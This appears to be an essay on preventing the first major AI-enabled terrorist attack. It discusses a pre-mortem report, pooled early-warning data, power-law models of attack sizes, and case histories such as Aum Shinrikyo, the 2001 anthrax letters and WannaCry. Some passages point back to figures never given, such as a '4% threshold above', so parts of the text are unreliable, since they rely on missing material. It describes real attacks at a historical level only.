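In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others published with the Belfer Center on October 15, 2026, does this for an attack that has not happened. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute, sketches two scenarios, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack.

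Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the aim was to help prevent a major attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed discussion so that there isn't a second or third. An attack counts as "major" if it passes either threshold in California's law (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). In the interview, Casper described two predictable features of such an attack.

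Casper expects the harm to come from biological, chemical or cyber misuse, the risks that companies and government institutes mainly worry about. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed more than 50 people would confirm this if investigators found that a model had contributed materially to the attack. The prediction would be refuted if a bombing planned with a chatbot killed as many people.

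The first event past the threshold could easily be a conventional attack such as a bombing, since terrorists have killed more than 50 people with ordinary weapons many times. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they had begun using AI years ago, and the group has used it in combat as well as daily operations. The plans that the Government Accountability Office obtained also included bombings. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. A conventional attack would not disprove the pre-mortem's nine predictions, which concern only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, but developers who had prepared only for those would not have prepared for it.

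Casper also expects that a very large incident will probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. Finding the model's weights on an attacker's computer would confirm this. An attack through a closed service with strong safeguards would refute it, as would one in which the only AI was a specialised closed tool.

The prediction can't fail if "poor" is judged after a successful attack, because almost everyone will then say that the safeguards were poor. By the standard of the Government Accountability Office's test, all four leading services already count as poor. Defining "poor" by a score fixed beforehand would solve this. On the public dashboard's measure for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Anthropic scored 85.7 and OpenAI 82.4, and no other developer scored above 65.4. If "poor" meant below 70, an attack carried out with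 either Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models would refute the prediction.

Attribution may also distort the result. Closed services keep logs, while an attacker who runs a model privately can destroy the machine. Closed models will therefore make up too large a share of the models investigators identify, and the open-weight half of the prediction could look wrong when it is right. A fair scorer would set aside cases where nobody could identify the model.

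Both are predictions about how an attack would happen, so years without one would neither confirm nor refute them. They are most useful for deciding where to look. If Casper is right about the model, the hosts and the police deserve more attention than they get, because they are the watchers who can best see how open-weight models are used.

### Whether watchers should pool what they see

Some patterns appear only when organizations combine their data. DNA synthesis companies see troubling orders and AI developers see troubling requests, but neither can compare the two trends alone. A shared early-warning function would collect data on both, check for common causes, and tell the people who can act.

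Parts of a system for watching these signals exist. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Chinese companies behind the strongest open-weight models were not members. Neither were many of the smaller companies that host such models for customers, though Amazon and Microsoft were. In November 2026 the United Nations' disarmament research institute concluded in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) that policy has not kept up with the spread of open models among malicious non-state groups. Özcan and colleagues want evaluators, security agencies and developers to take defined roles, and want a model's openness to depend on demonstrated safety.

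The objection about surveillance is strongest against screening individuals. In a hypothetical case, hosting companies screen 10 million users of open-weight models, ten of whom are planning mass harm. The screening catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Even with these optimistic figures, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with nine plotters. Someone would then have to read about 10,000 people's private conversations to find the nine, and plotters who knew about the screening would run a model at home instead. Monthly totals of suspicious requests, with no names attached, would show a trend while intruding far less on privacy.

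Many specialists expect gradual change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Such change would be easier to see in a consistent monthly count than in individual cases.

False alarms have a long history in this field. Bergen (2026) recalls that Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit after the September 11 attacks, and argues that officials who knew non-state groups' record with biological weapons might have been more sceptical that al-Qaeda could use them in a large attack. Lawson (2026) goes further in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, blaming technological doom stories in the late 1990s for drawing attention away from the jihadist threat, and sees the same mistake in today's warnings about AI.

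Critics are right that attention is limited, and a warning centre that called every new model a crisis would deserve to be ignored. But a run of false alarms doesn't by itself show that a threshold is wrong. With the 4% threshold above, 24 out of 25 alarms would be false, and a run of ten would contain only false alarms about two-thirds of the time (0.96^10 ≈ 66%). A centre should say at the start that most alarms will be false, and choose early responses that require few resources. It should also publish how each alarm turned out, so that critics can check whether its probabilities were accurate.

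It is harder to decide how much to keep secret. Police can't publish live cases, and an attacker who knew exactly which DNA orders draw attention could avoid them. But if everything were secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had ignored a threshold or quietly moved it. Officials could publish the thresholds for public test results, since an attacker gains little from knowing which score would make AISI raise an alarm. The detailed rules for flagging people and purchases would have to stay confidential, with an independent body checking how officials apply them.

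Supporters of open models also worry that a warning system will become an excuse to restrict releases. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way for users to truly own an AI, but acknowledges that they make gatekeeping impossible. The economic benefits of open models are plausible but poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but the estimate covers far more than AI, and they found few studies of open-weight models. Defenders also benefit, having found thousands of flaws with GLM-5.3.

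Breaking Defense gives even supporters of open models a reason to want a warning system. A major attack could bring hurried rules, including compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models, and these would probably be harsher than rules agreed in advance. Most of the useful responses to a warning, such as repairing software, screening DNA orders and disconnecting vulnerable equipment, also leave open models alone. Blocking a release, however, takes the model away from everyone who would have used it. If that cost $200 million instead of $20 million for the same reduction in risk, the probability needed to justify it would rise from 4% to 40%.

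## Whether small harms come before large ones

Officials who wait for a documented attack before acting assume that a smaller attack will come before a catastrophic one. If many people try to misuse a model, most should fail or do limited damage, so failures and small successes should appear before anyone causes mass harm. This pattern provides a warning only if attempts vary in size, someone notices and understands the small ones, and defenders have enough time to respond.

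### The argument that open release brings early warning

Some supporters of open-weight models think that releasing them gives early warning of larger harms. They argue that criminals try a new model as soon as they can download it, so its worst uses come to light while models are still only moderately dangerous. Governments see the damage and prepare for the next release. A closed model may become far more capable before anyone outside the company tries to do harm with it, and if its safeguards then fail, the first misuse could be much larger. On this view, a long record of modest misuse also gives a rough upper limit on the harm current open-weight models can do, because many people have been trying to do worse.

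Criminals move quickly, and were using ARTEX within weeks of its publication. The FBI's alert about it is the kind of public reaction we would expect if the argument is right.

Small harms are a less reliable guide to the upper limit on what AI can do. Many people have tried to steal passwords with AI, so their results are a fair guide to what it can do for a password thief. Far fewer have tried to make a biological weapon with it, so a lack of successes may only reflect the small number of attempts. Any warning from small harms also comes too late for the model that caused them, which stays in circulation while people find better ways to use it. And if open-weight models fell far behind closed ones, criminals' experiments with them would reveal little about the most dangerous systems.

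### How many small events to expect

Researchers often describe heavy-tailed harms with a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x falls as x to the power of minus a:

P(size > x) ∝ x^(−a)

A lower value of a means a heavier tail, with more very large events. Events above a small size s outnumber events above a large size L by:

(L/s)^a

Suppose "small" means at least 10 deaths and "large" means at least 1,000, so L/s is 100. If a is 1, there are 100 events with at least 10 deaths for every one with at least 1,000. If a is 1.4, there are 100^1.4, or about 631.

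These ratios are long-run averages, and they don't put the events in order. If events are independent, any one of them could be the large one, including the first. Each event above the small size has a chance p = (s/L)^a of also exceeding the large size, so the chance of at least one large event among the first k is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events above s for each one above L | 10 | 100 | 631 |
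| Chance that the first event is large | 10% | 1% | 0.16% |
| Chance of a large event in the first 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Chance of a large event in the first 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 15% |
| Events needed for an even chance of a large one | About 7 | 69 | 437 |

Hundreds of smaller events will probably come before the large one if a is 1.4, but there may be only a handful if a is 0.5.

Observers also miss things. Suppose they notice a fraction v of the small events. Unnoticed small events give no warning, so what matters is whether a noticed small event or a large one comes first. The chance that the noticed small event does is:

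v(1 − p) / [v(1 − p) + p]

| Share of small events that observers notice | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 47% | 91% | 98% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% | 86% |

Observers can miss 99% of small events and probably still get a warning before a large one, provided the small events are plentiful. If small events are scarce and observers miss most of them, the first sign they see will likely be the large event.

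### What the record of terrorist attacks shows

The best-studied data come from terrorism. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. For attacks that killed at least 10 people, they estimated an exponent of 2.4, give or take 0.1. That exponent describes the chance of an attack of exactly a given size, and the exponent for the chance of exceeding that size is one lower. So a is about 1.4, which corresponds to the more reassuring column in both tables.

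Even so, the largest attack did not follow a gradual rise in death tolls. The attack on New York on September 11, 2001 killed 2,749 people by the database's count. The next largest, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 and came six years later. Under a power law with a = 1.4, the largest event on record will be at least 5.5 times the size of the second largest about 9% of the time (5.5^−1.4).

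Clauset and Woodard left September 11 out of the data and asked how likely an attack that large would have been. Their power-law model gave each deadly attack a chance of about 0.000027 of reaching that size:

1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 30%

Two other curves fitted the data about as well and gave probabilities of 11% and 19%. Under any of these curves, an attack on that scale was a real possibility throughout the period, regardless of the smaller attacks in the previous few years.

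If large attacks are the rare extremes of the same activity as small ones, the number of small attacks should still be informative about the risk of large ones. Clauset and Woodard, for example, forecast the chance of another attack as large as September 11 somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021. In their models, the chance was 4% to 12% with about 400 deadly attacks a year, and 19% to 46% with 2,000 a year.

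But the count of deadly attacks would have given poor warning of the largest attack, in 2001. The lowest yearly count between 1998 and 2007 was 180, in 1999, two years before that attack. The count reached 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but no attack as large as the one in 2001 had followed when the data ended. A count of small attacks can help estimate the risk of a large one over decades without giving any useful warning of the next.

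### Whether one process produces both sizes

These calculations treat every attack as an independent draw from one unchanging worldwide process. Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to believe this in a strong sense, but find that it fits the data at a global scale over decades. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that statisticians who discussed their paper disputed the assumption. Attackers who learn from their mistakes will tend to fail before they succeed, which makes a warning before a large attack more likely than the calculations imply. A warning is less likely if attackers start with better tools or training.

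*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset, 2009) reports that the power law holds within each type of weapon, with different exponents, but breaks down when researchers separate attacks by region or tactic. An exponent fitted to all terrorist attacks may therefore be badly wrong for one method of attack.

Chemical and biological attacks probably include few small events for each large one. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, estimated a power-law exponent of 1.5 for the size of these attacks, counting injuries as well as deaths. With that exponent, only about 10 attacks exceed a given size for each one that exceeds 100 times that size. Varying the exponent by one standard error (0.2) in either direction gives a range of roughly 4 to 25.

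That estimate comes from 19 attacks. One of them, the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, accounts for about 96% of the recorded casualties. Clauset and colleagues warn that the database's figure for it, about 5,000, is too high, but even at 3,800 the share would be 95%. The data also leave out attacks that hurt nobody, which are the failures that would be most useful to count in a warning system.

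Open-weight models add a further difficulty because what attackers can do with them changes every few months. Small harms from GLM-5.2 could not have shown how large the harms from GLM-5.3, released two months later, might be. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened and that insurance specialists then estimate the probability and cost of each. The estimates would be uncertain, but they would cover harms that have not first occurred on a small scale.

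### Heinrich's accident triangle

Safety specialists have argued about a similar claim for decades. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. Many managers took this ratio, drawn as a triangle, to mean that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents. Others can no longer check Heinrich's original data, and critics doubt both that the ratio is fixed and that minor and fatal accidents share causes.

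Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested part of the claim on more than 27,000 American mines. They compared each mine's incidents in one year with whether anyone died there in the next:

| One more of these in a year | Change in the odds of a death the next year | After allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
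| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times | 1.37 times |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | +10% | No clear effect |
| Other reportable injury | +19% | No clear effect |
| Reportable incident without injury | +8% | +2% |

The middle column supports Heinrich, since every kind of lesser incident predicted deaths. But mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind, and adjusting for hours worked removed most of the effect. A rising count of AI-assisted crimes may likewise mostly reflect how many people use AI. Yorio and Moore could make this adjustment because mines report their working hours, but nobody has an equivalent figure for private use of open-weight models.

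After the correction, the most severe injuries were still the best warning. An analyst of AI misuse should therefore give more weight to a few attacks that nearly caused a disaster than to thousands of scams.

Evidence about causes supports the same conclusion. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and found that they differed in both type and contributing factors, though the sample is small and contains no minor accidents. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, General Motors' global safety director noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. Senior managers' faith in the triangle made it hard to interest them in the deadlier hazards. Injury statistics have also shown minor injuries declining steadily while serious ones stayed the same, according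 to The Safety Mag. Other studies have found that minor and severe accidents share causes, so the answer probably depends on the workplace and the kind of accident.

Small harms are most informative about large ones when both require the same abilities. Shutting down a small water company takes much of what an attack on a large one would take, but writing a thousand scam messages with a chatbot doesn't bring a pandemic any closer.

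### Aum Shinrikyo's unnoticed failures

Aum Shinrikyo seems to fit the claim well, since the cult failed for years before it succeeded. Its failures gave almost no warning:

| Date | What the cult did | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | Sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks near parliament, an airport and two US naval bases | Authorities noticed nothing |
| Summer 1993 | Sprayed what it hoped was deadly anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building | Neighbours complained of the smell |
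| June 27, 1994 | Released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people | Police suspected a local resident |
| March 20, 1995 | Released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains | The cult's weapons programme became known worldwide |

Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004) reconstructed the rooftop attack in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. Residents made 118 complaints in a single day. Officials asked to inspect the building, but the cult refused. The officials photographed the mist and stored a sample of the fluid in a refrigerator, but did not agree to have it tested for microbes until November 1999. The public did not learn what had happened until May 1996, when the cult's leader appeared in court. The material was harmless, so no patient went to a hospital with symptoms that might have alerted a doctor.

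Aum Shinrikyo's first attack to be recognised as an attack, in Matsumoto, put about 200 people in hospital for at least a night, according to Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*. If most of those injuries count as serious, the attack passed the threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. In that case, an official who waited for a small successful attack before acting would have acted only after a catastrophe.

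Police then had time to prevent the next attack. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a book by the official who oversaw the investigation, reports that police had learned by August 1994 that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin, and that on November 16 a police laboratory confirmed sarin residue in soil from near an Aum site. Even the public had a clue, because the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the residue on its front page on January 1, 1995, according to FCCJ, Japan's foreign correspondents' club.

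The subway attack came 124 days after the laboratory result. Police had spent those months worrying about the danger to officers, arranging protective equipment and working out which regional force had jurisdiction. They set a raid for March 22, but the attack came on March 20, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. American agencies had even less warning. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) quotes a senior law enforcement official who admitted that the cult "weren't on our radar screen".

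*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) concludes that failed attacks may be warning signs of more successful ones, and that a firm response to a group's early crimes may prevent later ones. This is good advice for failures that come to light. But most of what Bleek knows about the failed biological attacks comes from interviews with former leaders of the cult, which Yuki, Hough and colleagues conducted long afterwards and reported in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Apparently nobody had questioned the leaders in detail about the biological programme before then, because it had caused no casualties.

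Today, a group like Aum might ask an AI model why its attempts were failing. If it ran an open-weight model privately, its failures could stay as hidden as Aum's were in 1990, and it might correct them sooner.

### The anthrax letters

In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American news organisations and then to two senators. Investigators have recovered four of the letters, two postmarked September 18 and two postmarked October 9. The first set caused less severe illness, so in this case a smaller harm came three weeks before a larger one.

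*Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports that nine people fell ill with anthrax between September 22 and October 1. Laboratory tests had identified the disease in only one of them, a man in Florida, before the second set of letters was mailed. Two of the others had worked for NBC and were not diagnosed until October 12.

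The warning came late but still helped protect people. When Senate staff opened one of the letters on October 15, health officials quickly gave antibiotics to those who might have breathed in the powder, which Jernigan and colleagues think almost certainly prevented illness. About 32,000 people in several states eventually started preventive treatment. But investigators had not expected sealed envelopes to infect the people who sorted them, and two postal workers in the Washington area died. In all, 22 people became ill and five died.

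The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks alone. Ivins died before any trial, and Physics Today's *Scientific evidence insufficient against Ivins in anthrax case, says independent review panel* (2011) reports that a National Research Council panel found the scientific evidence could not by itself prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, the earliest warning signs were in his psychiatric records. CBS News' *Panel* reports that a court-ordered review found Ivins would have lost his security clearance over those records, but background investigators never followed them up. Colleagues who saw him deteriorate in his last months at the laboratory did not report it.

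An insider can learn the necessary skills in an ordinary job, so there may be no suspicious failures to notice. AI could give outsiders some of the same advantage if it let them practise and correct mistakes in private.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Officials had far more warning of WannaCry, self-spreading ransomware that hit organisations around the world on May 12, 2017. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation*, it was the largest cyberattack ever to affect the National Health Service in England, but attackers had already hit individual hospital trusts. The government had told trusts in 2014 to plan to move off old software. The health department received a warning about cyberattacks a year before WannaCry, and the service's central technology body sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling organisations to patch their systems.

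Scientific American's *WannaCry Report Shows NHS Chiefs Knew of Security Danger* says those repairs would have protected the vulnerable systems and blames management for the failure. It adds that WannaCry was unsophisticated, and that an attack through a flaw nobody knew about could do much more damage.

The earlier attacks showed that hospitals were vulnerable, but not that so many organisations would be hit on the same day. A better sign came on April 14, 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools apparently obtained from the US National Security Agency. WannaCry's makers used one of these tools so that their program would spread by itself. Once the tools were public, anyone could copy them, as anyone can copy an open-weight model. Defenders had four weeks between the tools' publication and the attack.

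NotPetya followed 46 days after WannaCry, on June 27, and exploited the same Windows flaw. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to multinational companies. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion, at least ten times the $1 billion threshold for catastrophe. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

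WannaCry was a very public warning, but it was not enough to stop NotPetya from spreading, partly because many organisations had still not installed the patch and partly because NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to reach patched machines. The two attacks also had different makers with different aims. Observers who had followed the growth of criminal ransomware would have learned a lot about weak defences but little about when a state would choose to exploit them.

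### Fake nude images, where harm accumulates in public

AI-made nude images of real people are an example of misuse in which small harms do give reliable warning of large ones. An image costs almost nothing to make, and the maker can see at once whether it looks convincing and try again if it doesn't. Victims often find out, because the images circulate among people who know them.

The spread of fake nudes shows that even many clear, early warnings can go without an adequate response for years. In June 2019, the developer of an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes withdrew it within days of a news report, but copies kept circulating. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that fake nudes of them were being shared, and their mothers went to the press. The United States did not pass a federal law against publishing such images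 without consent until May 2025, nearly six years after the app appeared.

No single image could pass the threshold for catastrophe. The harm to society is the sum of a great many separate acts, so a large total cannot arrive before the small harms that make it up. In cyberattack and biology, one act can do most of the damage:

| | Fake nude images | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
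| Cost of another attempt | Almost nothing | Usually low | High |
| Does the attacker learn quickly whether it worked? | Yes | Usually | Often not |
| Do victims recognise the harm? | Often, once they learn of the image | Often, but sometimes months later | Often not at first, because the illness may look natural |
| Do failures leave evidence? | They hardly matter | Some, in logs and malware collections | Rarely any that outsiders would understand |
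| Where most of the harm comes from | Many separate acts | Many small attacks and a few huge ones | A few events |

Cyberattacks also cost little and give quick feedback, so criminals make many attempts, and some of their failures are discovered. But one success can spread further. If thousands of organisations run the same faulty program, an attacker who has only ever broken into one of them may be able to break into the rest within a day.

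Hardly any of these features apply to biology. Beginners who fail at laboratory work, as most did in the trial by Hong and colleagues, leave nothing for the public to notice. People who catch a contagious disease also spread it without any further effort by the attacker, so even a small attempt can do great harm, and the first successful one could be catastrophic.

### How far an absence of small harms should reassure

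AI-run cyberattacks have already caused small harms, so the useful sign to watch for is medium-sized ones. By early December 2026, the public record contained AI-run thefts of credentials and intrusions into hospitals and banks, but no case in which an open-weight model had clearly helped someone shut down a hospital network or a power supply for days. This absence is fairly good evidence that ordinary criminals are not close to causing a catastrophe through cyberattacks, because they attack often and want payment, and many of their victims cannot hide a long shutdown. It is weak evidence about states and other patient attackers, who can prepare quietly and may have no reason to start small. The evidence also goes out of date quickly, since a new model or a newly published flaw could change what criminals can do within weeks.

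Chemical attacks are harder to judge. Making a chemical weapon can leave traces that neighbours and police may notice, such as the dead vegetation near Aum's site in Yamanashi. Victims also fall ill quickly and close to the release. A lack of suspicious purchases, fumes or poisonings is therefore mildly reassuring, provided that someone would connect such signs if they appeared. In Aum's case, police took months to make the connection, even after seven people had died.

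For biology, an absence of small attacks should provide very little reassurance. The database that Clauset and colleagues used contains 19 chemical and biological attacks with casualties in about 38 years, or one every two years. If open-weight models doubled that rate and attacks occurred independently, the chance of a year without any would fall from about 61% to 37%. A year without attacks therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.37/0.61, or about 0.6, for a doubled rate over an unchanged one. An analyst who initially thought the two equally likely would still put the chance of doubling at 38% after such a year.

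Five quiet years in a row would be stronger evidence and would lower that figure to about 8%. But developers would have released many generations of open-weight models by then, and the analyst could learn almost nothing about the newest ones from the first quiet years.
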